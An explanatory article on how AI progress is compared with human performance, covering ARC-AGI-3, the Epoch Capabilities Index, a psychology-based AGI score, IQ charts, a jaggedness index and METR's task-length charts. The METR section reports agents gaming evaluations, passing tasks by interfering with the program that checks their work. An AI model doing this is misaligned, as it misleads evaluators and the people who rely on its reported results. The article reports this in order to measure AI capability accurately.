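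With the adapter, Astra passed the median result, counted in actions, of the members of the public who succeeded on each level the first time they saw it. It was still far more expensive than people. The 99.9 percent run cost almost $19,000, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted. Astra's Standard score of 62.7 percent, achieved under stricter conditions, did not pass that median, but it did pass the average tester if that person, with failures included, would have scored lower.

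ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most human work.

### Baselines that AI has and hasn't crossed

The table includes Stanford HAI's results on three more tests. LongBench v2 has questions about very long documents, Video-MMMU measures how much a viewer learns from an educational video, and ClockBench tests reading the time from pictures of analogue clocks. Those results date from early 2026 at the latest, and newer models may have closed the gaps. On OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, AI's score had already risen from about 12 percent to 66.3 percent, within six points of the human score.

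| Test | Human group | Result | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | Paid annotators, mostly by majority vote | Crossed: AI 90.3, people 89.8 | By March 2021 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Majority vote of about five online workers | Crossed: AI ahead by 4.1 points | By 2023 |
| LongBench v2 | Experts with a 15-minute limit | Crossed: AI 57.7%, people 53.7% | 2025 |
| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter | Median of the members of the public who finished each level | Crossed: AI used fewer actions on 96% of levels | September 2026 |
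| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | The same people | Not crossed: AI 62.7%, baseline 100% | September 2026 |
| Video-MMMU, gain from watching | Experts | Not crossed: AI 15.6 points, people 33.1 | 2025 |
| ClockBench | Human participants | Not crossed: AI 50.1%, people 90.1% | Early 2026 |

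## Combined scores: capability indices, AGI scores and IQ charts

A single benchmark is a poor tool for following AI over many years, because it soon becomes saturated and can compare only models that were tested on it. Researchers try to get around these limits with a composite index, one number computed from a system's results on many benchmarks.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The best-known example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI updates as new results come in. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) explain the method behind it in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It resembles item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. An S-shaped curve links them:

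Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(-α × (C - D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. A more capable model should score higher, and the slope determines how quickly the score rises.

A computer program adjusts all these values together until the expected scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the total if every model had taken every test. They gave the program no release dates or figures for training computation, so the rise in capability they found over time comes from the scores alone.

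In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a test of writing machine-learning programs for unusual problems, both have a difficulty of 145.4. The slope is 0.21 for ARC-AGI and 0.08 for WeirdML. Suppose model A has taken only ARC-AGI and scored 72 percent, while model B has taken only WeirdML and scored 59 percent. For model A, 0.21 × (C - 145.4) = ln(0.72/0.28) ≈ 0.94, so its capability C is about 150. The same calculation for model B, with a slope of 0.08, also gives about 150. The two models get the same capability although their scores are 13 points apart and they have no test in common.

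Suppose model C scores 72 percent on ARC-AGI but only 39 percent on WeirdML. The first score corresponds to a capability of 150 and the second to 140. By least squares, the capability that best fits both scores is about 148. It is closer to 150 because ARC-AGI's steeper curve makes its score more sensitive to capability. A model at 148 should score about 65 percent on ARC-AGI and 56 percent on WeirdML, so the single number gives an ARC-AGI score 7 points too low and a WeirdML score 17 points too high.

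The real index includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10 and 90 percent. The current version uses Bayesian statistics to estimate a range of plausible values for each capability.

### What the points mean

The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues put zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense, and fixed the unit by giving WinoGrande a slope of 1. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on that scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65. For the ECI, Epoch AI shifts and stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. One ECI point is therefore a twentieth of the distance between those two models, and an ECI of zero doesn't mean zero ability. A model at 165 isn't 10 percent more capable than one at 150, just as 22 degrees Celsius isn't 10 percent hotter than 20.

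Differences between scores are more meaningful. Under the index's formula, a 10-point gain multiplies a model's odds of answering an ARC-AGI question correctly by about eight, whatever its starting score. Epoch AI warns that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to the index.

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
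| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 124.2 to 130.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | Fixed |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

Apart from GPT-5's fixed value, these figures come from Epoch AI's table of frontier models, and they predate GPT-6 Astra. The last two models are clearly well ahead of GPT-5, but the gap of 0.8 between them is much smaller than the uncertainty in either score, so the index can't show which is more capable.

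All these values can shift when Epoch AI adds results, even for a model with no new scores. Faults in the benchmarks also affect the index. If a developer trains a model to do well on particular tests, the model's ECI will be too high. A specialised model can get a low ECI despite being very good in its own field.

A chart of the ECI has no crossover point, because the scale contains no people.

### Human groups entered as models

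The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to add people to the scale. Its researchers collected human scores from benchmark papers, sorted them into groups and entered each group in the data as if it were another model. The fitting program then estimated each group's capability on Ho and colleagues' original scale.

| Human group | Capability | Comparison with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | Models passed this level in late 2022 |
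| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | Models passed it in early 2024; Claude 3 Opus is just above |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | Models reached it in 2025; Gemini 2.5 Pro is level |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | GPT-5, the best model in the data at 2.81, is below |
| Top performer | 4.53 | GPT-5 is far below |

These figures cover only technical and scientific tests. The researchers left out 8 of the 38 benchmarks, mainly common-sense tests and visual puzzles, because people and AI find different things hard in them. When the researchers included those eight, the average human ranked above both the skilled generalist and the domain expert.

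That absurd result follows from how the scale works. The program estimates a benchmark's difficulty largely from how badly AI models do on it. Suppose a common-sense test that most models fail has a difficulty of 3 and a slope of 1. If ordinary people score 84 percent on it, their estimated capability is about 4.7. If experts take only a science test with a difficulty of 2 and the same slope, and score 70 percent, their estimated capability is about 2.8, even though they would presumably have passed the common-sense test easily.

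The researchers tried filling these gaps with estimated scores. Most of the expert groups then moved back above the average human, but the average human's score was still higher than the researchers thought plausible. They blame missing data, and more complete human testing would probably put the groups in a sensible order. But it wouldn't make the tests equally hard for people and AI. The researchers point out that we can safely assume someone who solves a PhD-level chemistry problem can also answer a common-sense question about time or space, whereas AI models often do better on the chemistry than on the common-sense question.

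Even on the technical tests, the human levels rest on very few scores. The domain-expert level uses three. Two groups of specialists scored 81.2 and 69.7 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and the third score is an estimate for MMLU, a broad knowledge test, by its creators. The top-performer level combines two people's scores, one from the best player of GeoBench, a test of working out where a picture was taken, and the other from a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad who took a mathematics test. One of the skilled generalists' scores is 21.9 percent on GPQA Diamond, slightly less than random guessing would earn on its four-option questions.

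The researchers forecast that AI will reach the top performer's level by October 2027, but advise caution because human data are sparse and benchmarks are imperfect. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that AI clearly hasn't passed domain experts, since experts still have jobs. The researchers replied that real experts, working under time limits, had scored lower than the leading models on these tests. That reply is fair, but the table can't show that AI has passed any of these groups in general, because the eight excluded benchmarks included some of the tasks on which people do best compared with AI.

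### Whether one ability lies behind the scores

A single capability number makes most sense if models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. Ho and colleagues concede that no single number can fully describe a model, but they found that theirs works rather well. The share of the variation in scores that their formula accounts for (R²) averaged 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40.

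The combined score also correlates strongly with a model's time horizon, which was not used to calculate it. The time horizon is the length of task that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The combined score accounted for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. The median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data for the same comparison was 62 percent. Some of these benchmarks did better than the combined score, but each was compared on at most 13 models.

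Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies in which various AI abilities rose closely with the computation used in pretraining. This suggests that the common factor arises because developers make each generation of models with more computation and better methods, which improves most abilities at once. Similarly, vocabulary and shoe size rise together among children aged 4 to 14 because both increase with age. Researchers could better test whether one underlying ability connects two skills by comparing models of about the same date and cost.

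Such comparisons show differences between models that can't be seen from the single number. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models often did better than expected on SWE-bench Verified, which tests the ability to fix software, and worse than expected on GeoBench. Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. This is probably because Anthropic concentrated more on programming and Google on images.

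Greg Burnham, writing for Epoch AI, applied principal component analysis to models' scores. This method finds the few combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. According to Ho and colleagues, two components explained most of the variation. The first corresponded roughly to general capability. Burnham called the second "Claudiness", because it combined strong programming with weak vision and mathematics, a profile common among Claude models. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab lists four other studies that found a small number of separate skills, such as reasoning, language modelling and following instructions.

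The main factor depends on which tests go into the analysis. Ho and colleagues think their collection is probably biased towards mathematics and reasoning. They also point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions would be the same. A collection with many more vision tests could therefore rank the same models differently. Epoch AI partly addresses this by publishing separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity. For example, a model with a general ECI of 155 can have a mathematics ECI of 160, which means it does as well on mathematics as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160.

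The evidence supports using one number to track broad progress among AI models, as long as nobody relies on small differences in score. The evidence for using it to compare AI with people is much weaker. A factor that fits language models doesn't necessarily fit humans, and the fact that this one puts the average human in the wrong place suggests that it doesn't.

### Ten abilities from human psychology

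Hendrycks and colleagues instead based their AGI score on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from more than a century of test results. The score covers ten broad abilities from the theory, each worth up to 10 percentage points. A total of 100 means that a system matches a highly proficient, well-educated adult in all ten.

| Ability | Example of what it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
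|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, common sense | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Finding the rule in a new problem | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Updating a list while holding it in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Remembering yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
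| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and making pictures | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Recognising speech and rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, writing and reacting quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Ten of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero because it couldn't process images or sound. On-the-spot reasoning and mathematics added 13. Memory storage and speed added nothing. To test memory storage, a tester might ask a model to name a person it met yesterday or recall the ending of a novel draft it read that day. Both models scored zero on all three parts of memory storage: linking new facts, remembering the gist of a story and repeating something exactly.

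Users may not notice the gap, because developers let models consult very long texts while answering. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", meaning a strength that hides a weakness. They argue that this workaround is expensive and fails on work that requires days or weeks of accumulated experience. Giving a model a search engine can similarly hide its tendency to invent facts.

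The score is based on descriptions of tasks rather than a fixed set of questions. This lets anyone grade a model and makes it harder for developers to train for the test, but two graders can reach different totals. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* counts it as a strength that researchers set the score's structure before they tested any AI, so a system can't pass by excelling at a convenient selection of abilities. But the paper also finds the definition ambiguous about whether a system passes if it can do a task only when a person prompts it.

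The theory doesn't determine the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues gave the ten abilities equal weight to reward breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. They also warn that a system with a total of 90 percent and no memory storage would have a form of amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten scores with the total.

The AGI score is capped at a human level, so it is useful for finding what a model still lacks compared with people, but not for measuring how far it has surpassed them. A system that does mathematics better than any person gets 10 points for it, the same as a proficient adult, and the scale ends at 100.

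In August 2026 the definition's website still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the official figures were a year behind the best models. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, a co-author of the definition, gave a 50 percent chance that a model would score at least 95 by the end of 2028 and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident. Full marks for the other nine abilities would give 90, so a score of 95 requires at least half marks for memory storage, where both tested models scored zero.

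### IQ charts

An IQ chart puts AI models on the scale psychologists use for people. The chart's maker gives each model the questions from an intelligence test, counts the right answers and looks up the IQ a person with that result would receive.

An IQ score shows how a person ranks against other people. Psychologists give a test to a large sample of people, set the average result at 100 and count each standard deviation as 15 points. If people average 36 right answers out of 60, with a standard deviation of 8, someone with 52 right answers is two standard deviations above average. That person has an IQ of 130, higher than about 98 percent of people. A model that gets 52 right is also given an IQ of 130, using the same conversion.

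A model's IQ score correctly shows how many people it would beat on the test's questions. A person's score also suggests a good deal about their abilities outside the test, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that this link need not hold for other kinds of systems. GPT-5, for example, got full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories, a combination that would indicate a serious medical problem in a person with an IQ of 130.

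Test conditions also matter, because the table of norms applies to people who see the questions for the first time in the standard format. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rephrasing questions to check for contamination, but the old norms no longer strictly apply to a rephrased question. Nor do they strictly apply when a tester describes a picture puzzle in words for a model that can't see it.

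High IQ values are especially weak evidence. Only about one person in 740 has an IQ above 145, so a sample of 2,000 people would contain two or three of them. A chart that puts a model at 160 relies on extrapolating beyond almost everyone who took the test. *General capability*, an essay arguing that AI has no good vertical axis, points out that the step from an IQ of 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100, because the intervals depend on psychologists' assumptions. It makes the same criticism of the ECI.

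### A number for jaggedness

A total or an average can't show how uneven a system's abilities are, so Morris, Dan Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) propose a separate measure of unevenness in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*. For each task, they convert the model's score (x) into a z-score, which is how many human standard deviations (σ) the score is above or below the human average (μ).

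They then clip the result at a limit, for example 3, so that anything above +3 counts as +3 and anything below -3 as -3. Without a limit, one task on which AI is vastly superhuman could swamp all the others. The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of the clipped z-scores:

z = (x - μ) / σ, clipped to between -3 and +3

J = √(average of (z - mean z)²)

The index measures only how uneven a model's performance is relative to people's. An index of 0 means that the model is above or below people by the same amount on every task, so a model that was two standard deviations worse than people at everything would get 0.

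Morris and colleagues work through two tasks. On AIME 2025, a mathematics contest scored out of 15, human competitors averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. On ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the visual puzzles, people averaged 64.2 percent with a standard deviation of 22.8.

| Model | AIME score | Mathematics z | ARC-AGI-1 score | Visual reasoning z | Mean z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
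| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | -1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, the index is half the distance between the z-scores. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it is half of 3.01, or about 1.50. The newer model has a smaller gap because it improved much more on the puzzles, and Morris and colleagues read the fall of 0.6 as Gemini becoming smoother. They present the figures as an illustration of the method and leave real measurements to later research. Two tasks are far too few to show whether the model became smoother overall, since adding a third task on which it had improved little could reverse the result.

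The two human groups also differ. AIME participants are strong young mathematicians, whom Morris and colleagues treat as experts, while the ARC-AGI-1 figures describe the general population. An average adult would solve very few AIME problems, so compared with that group, both models would probably reach the limit of +3 in mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Pro's index would then be about 2.0 instead of 1.50, and Gemini 3 Pro's about 1.3 instead of 0.91.

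The tests have ceilings too. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within two points of the maximum on the AIME, so its successor could score only slightly higher. A system with perfect scores on both tests would get z-scores of 2.50 and 1.57 and an index of 0.47. That jaggedness would come entirely from how human scores are distributed on the two tests.

Clipping has the opposite effect on very strong systems. Suppose a model is 4 standard deviations above people on one task and 40 above them on another. Both results become +3, so the index is 0, the same as for a perfectly even system. If AI improved until it was more than 3 standard deviations above people on every task, a chart of this index would fall to 0 even if the real unevenness kept growing.

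## Charts of how long a task AI can complete

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, charts each leading model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate. METR measures task length in human working time, so readers can compare AI with people from the chart alone, whereas a test score needs a human score beside it. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls METR's benchmark a bellwether of AI progress but thinks its design isn't good enough for that role.

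### From timed people to a fitted curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with a set of 170 tasks, nearly all from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six take a person between 1 and 30 seconds; one of these is to pick out the shell script from a list of four file names. Most of the others take between a minute and 30 hours. One that takes about an hour is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, after working out the conversion from examples. Seven are machine learning research problems that take eight hours each.

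Kwa and colleagues then timed skilled professionals on the tasks. These professionals had about five years' experience on average. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person takes 1 hour and another takes 4, the geometric mean is 2 hours, while the ordinary average would be 2.5. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks themselves, as they had no timed attempts for these.

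Next they ran AI agents, which are models with software that lets them act on a computer, about eight times on each task. They counted every run as a success or a failure and fitted a curve to each agent's results:

Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, and β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon.

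Suppose an invented agent attempts ten tasks at each of three lengths.

| Time a person needs | Tasks completed | Success rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 9 of 10 | 85% |
| 2 hours | 4 of 10 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 2 of 10 | 15% |

A computer program finds the values of h and β that make these results most probable, which are 2 hours and about 1.25. The 50% horizon is 2 hours even though the agent completed fewer than half of the two-hour tasks, because the curve is fitted to all 30 results. The curve reaches 80 percent at about 40 minutes, which is the agent's 80% horizon. For real models, Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones.

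The 50% horizon was 2 seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, from 2025. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95 percent interval of 166 to 240 days). The horizon for o3 was above the line, a hint that growth had sped up since 2024.

### What a two-hour horizon means

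METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation publishes its estimates, explains that a two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by the time a person needs to complete them. Many people think it means that an AI system can work alone for two hours, but running an agent all night doesn't demonstrate an eight-hour horizon. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go.

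METR doesn't count a long list of short tasks as a long task. It would treat 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each solve one. Its typical long task is more like fixing a complicated program where each fix exposes a new bug.

Even among tasks about as long as an agent's 50% horizon, its chance of success can vary widely from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on METR's first set of tasks. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. So for many tasks, the outcome depends much more on what the task involves than on luck.

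### The human line that readers add

Each height on METR's chart is the time a person needs for a task. The chart has no human baseline for AI to cross, because a person given that much time can finish the task. People do fail sometimes, and in the 2025 paper they succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks. METR could fit the same kind of curve to those attempts, but many contractors failed for reasons that had little to do with the task, so the curve would be a poor guide to human limits.

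AI agents also get no extra credit for outperforming people. When a task has a range of scores, METR sets a pass mark that represents human performance. An agent whose program runs twice as fast as the best human version gets the same score as one that barely passes. The chart can show that AI matches competent people on longer and longer tasks, but not that its work is better than theirs.

Readers fill the gap by choosing a length of time that sounds like a job. Faisal (2026) uses a working week in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. Kwa and colleagues extended their trend for software tasks to a milestone of one working month, or 167 hours. Second Thoughts complains in *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* that some readers went much further and took Kwa and colleagues' paper as confirmation that AGI would arrive within five years.

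Nothing in the data favours one of these lines over another. Choosing the year instead of the month would delay the supposed crossover by about 13 months at the recent pace, because a year is 12 times as long, or about 3.6 doublings. In a note that METR published nine months later, one of the paper's main authors mentions an argument that AGI would have an infinite horizon, in which case no line on the chart could mark its arrival.

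It isn't clear what a very long horizon would mean. The author asks whether an AI system with a three-year horizon could replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or could do the whole job independently. None of METR's tasks involved ongoing interaction with a person, so its data can't show which.

### The people behind the hours

Witkin objects that METR relies on an "exceedingly small, biased sample of their peers". Most of the people METR timed had attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and many tasks had only a few successful attempts. A different group could easily have been faster or slower.

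That would change the horizons but not necessarily the trend. If people need half as long as METR thinks for every task, every model's horizon halves and the doubling time stays the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested this by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version. But a consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people's times moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

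METR leaves out failed attempts when it estimates how long tasks take people. If someone gives up after eight hours, that is some evidence that the task takes longer than eight hours. ErnestScribbler found that including such evidence raised AI's time horizons by 28 to 47 percent, so leaving it out makes AI look weaker.

METR times people who are new to each project, which has the opposite effect and makes the horizons longer. When Kwa and colleagues tested a small set of real repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The agents' success rate fitted the contractors' times but was lower than the maintainers' times predicted. If the same ratio held for longer tasks, a 40-hour horizon would correspond to 2 to 8 hours of work for someone who knew the project well. METR accepts this and advises readers to treat its human times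 as those of a new hire or a freelancer.

The trend would be wrong if the errors grew or shrank with the length of the task. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and METR would underestimate both the newest models' horizons and the speed of progress. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR. The METR note reports a related worry from Tom Cunningham, a colleague of its author, that most of the longer tasks have no timed attempts. If METR consistently overestimated or underestimated their lengths, it could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

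### Whether length measures difficulty

The chart also depends on the assumption that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. This worked well on average in the 2025 data, where the length of a task accounted for roughly 80 percent of the variation in models' average success. In its formula, METR also assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes people adds the same amount of difficulty.

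In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped that assumption and recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both tenfold gains look equally large on the chart.

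This makes part of the history look more impressive than it was. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, so most of that tenfold rise happened in the easy stretch. But the easy stretch can't explain the growth since then, from 40 minutes to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

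The link between length and difficulty may also fail on other kinds of tasks. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price didn't predict whether a model would succeed. Price should roughly track the hours a job takes, and the METR note's author says he still doesn't know why the link doesn't hold there.

Witkin's other main complaint is that the tasks are too tidy, and METR largely agrees. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a computer can score every task, that none involves cooperating or competing with others, and that few limit resources or penalize a single mistake. To see how much this mattered, they rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both.

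That result is reassuring about the trend only within METR's set of tasks, where even the messy ones are scored automatically. METR later found that agents performed substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. Developers can also train models on any automatically scored task, so METR would have to design more realistic tasks than AI companies do to avoid overestimating what models can do elsewhere. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks in the company's own research work in October 2026.

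### The 50 percent bar

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a 50 percent success rate is a low standard, because unreliability is the main problem with current AI. He was writing after METR added Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to the chart in May 2026 with a horizon of about 16 hours. At an 80 percent success rate, its horizon was only about 4 hours, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

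METR answers that the two horizons have grown at nearly the same rate. In the 2025 paper, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207, and METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because METR reads both horizons off the same curve. If β is the same for every model, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so the two must double at the same rate. The METR note acknowledges that they aren't fully independent estimates and favors a more flexible curve when there are enough tasks to fit one.

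A 99% horizon would be more useful for work where mistakes have serious consequences, but METR can't measure it yet. By one estimate, measuring it would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones. If design errors made 2 percent of the tasks impossible, a perfect agent would score 98 percent, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

Marcus is right that nobody should give a model every task shorter than its 50% horizon. But 50% is a reasonable bar for tracking progress, since METR can estimate that horizon with far fewer tasks than a higher bar would require.

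### Running out of long tasks

METR can measure a model's horizon well only if it has plenty of tasks that the model fails. As models improved, METR began to run short of such tasks. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from 1 hour and 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. For Claude Opus 4.6, Lee reports an interval from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein, who works at METR, stressed that the estimate was extremely noisy.

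The intervals become so wide because, once the horizon lies beyond the longest task, the estimate depends on how the curve continues. Suppose the invented agent's successor completes all ten of the 30-minute tasks, nine of the two-hour tasks and seven of the eight-hour tasks. The same calculation gives it a 50% horizon of about 15 hours, or two working days. If it completes nine of the eight-hour tasks instead of seven, a change in only two of the 30 results, its horizon rises to about 170 hours, or a working month.

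Estimates for recent models are also sensitive to small choices in the analysis. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its regularization, a technique that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent but had less effect on older ones. Two months later, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

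Cheating makes the problem worse. Agents sometimes get a passing score without doing the task, for instance by interfering with the program that checks their work. METR searches for such runs, and its reviewers decide how to score them. If two of the nine eight-hour successes in the example were cheats, the agent's horizon would be about 15 hours if METR counted those runs as failures and 170 if it counted them as successes. In June 2026, METR's estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270, depending on how it scored cheating.

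When a model cheats on a task, the run doesn't show whether it could have done the work honestly, so neither figure is simply correct. For someone deciding whether to delegate a task, a cheat is a failure, so the lower figure is safer to use.

Others tried to get around the shortage by estimating horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Naam, the 80% horizon doubled with each rise of about five points on the index among the models METR had tested. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal version of the index to estimate that the best models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. His estimate assumes the pattern continues beyond the tasks on which anyone has observed it.

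### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with a longer and more varied set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the update's results for publicly available models on work that could speed up AI research and development. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

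Faisal, citing the news site The Information, writes that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task AI could complete was doubling about every 3.6 months, which makes it ten times as long each year. If it doubled every 207 days, as in the original paper, it would become about 3.4 times as long each year.

The table combines figures from Kwa and colleagues for GPT-2, from Lee for the next five models, from Marcus for Mythos Preview, and from Faisal for Astra. METR changed its tasks over these years, so small differences between rows mean little.

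| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | About 16 hours, the limit of the old tasks |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

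If a working week is 40 hours, the last row is consistent with the reported pace. An increase from 12 hours in February to 40 in September is about 1.7 doublings in seven months, or one every four months.

The one-week figure is uncertain because people haven't completed most tasks of that length under test conditions. The 2025 paper used about 800 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours. The same number of week-long attempts would take about 32,000 hours, or 16 years of one person's full-time work. In the version of the chart that METR (2026) released in January, only 5 of the 31 long tasks had measured human times. Where METR lacks reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or the time someone took while checking that the task worked. The tasks in the November update are longer, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) also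 describes their lengths as estimates. If experts overestimate week-long tasks by a factor of two, the true horizon would be half a week.

METR also tested models on work that needs judgement and can't be scored automatically. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America, which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

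Models got better at designing evaluations. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". But METR found none of the designs useful, so either its bar must be lower than usefulness or the two judgements measure different things. The judges design evaluations for a living, so they may also expect more than an ordinary professional could deliver.

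These results test the wider claim about human intelligence better than another doubling of the horizon would, because they cover a kind of work that the original tasks left out. But two tasks are too few to show how large the gap is, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long studied AI evaluation, welcomed the more open-ended tests and wasn't surprised that the models fell short.

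### Horizons in other domains

When METR applied its method to other domains, it found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. Horizons for mathematics were fairly close to those for software. Horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, partly because models were bad at interpreting what they saw. At that ratio, a model that could complete four-hour software tasks could complete screen-based tasks of only about 2 to 6 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about 2 minutes, according to the METR note.

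A factor of 40 to 100 is five to seven doublings. If both horizons doubled every seven months, screen-based work would trail software by three to four years. At the faster recent pace, the lag would be about two years. It would disappear only if AI improved faster at screen-based work than at software.

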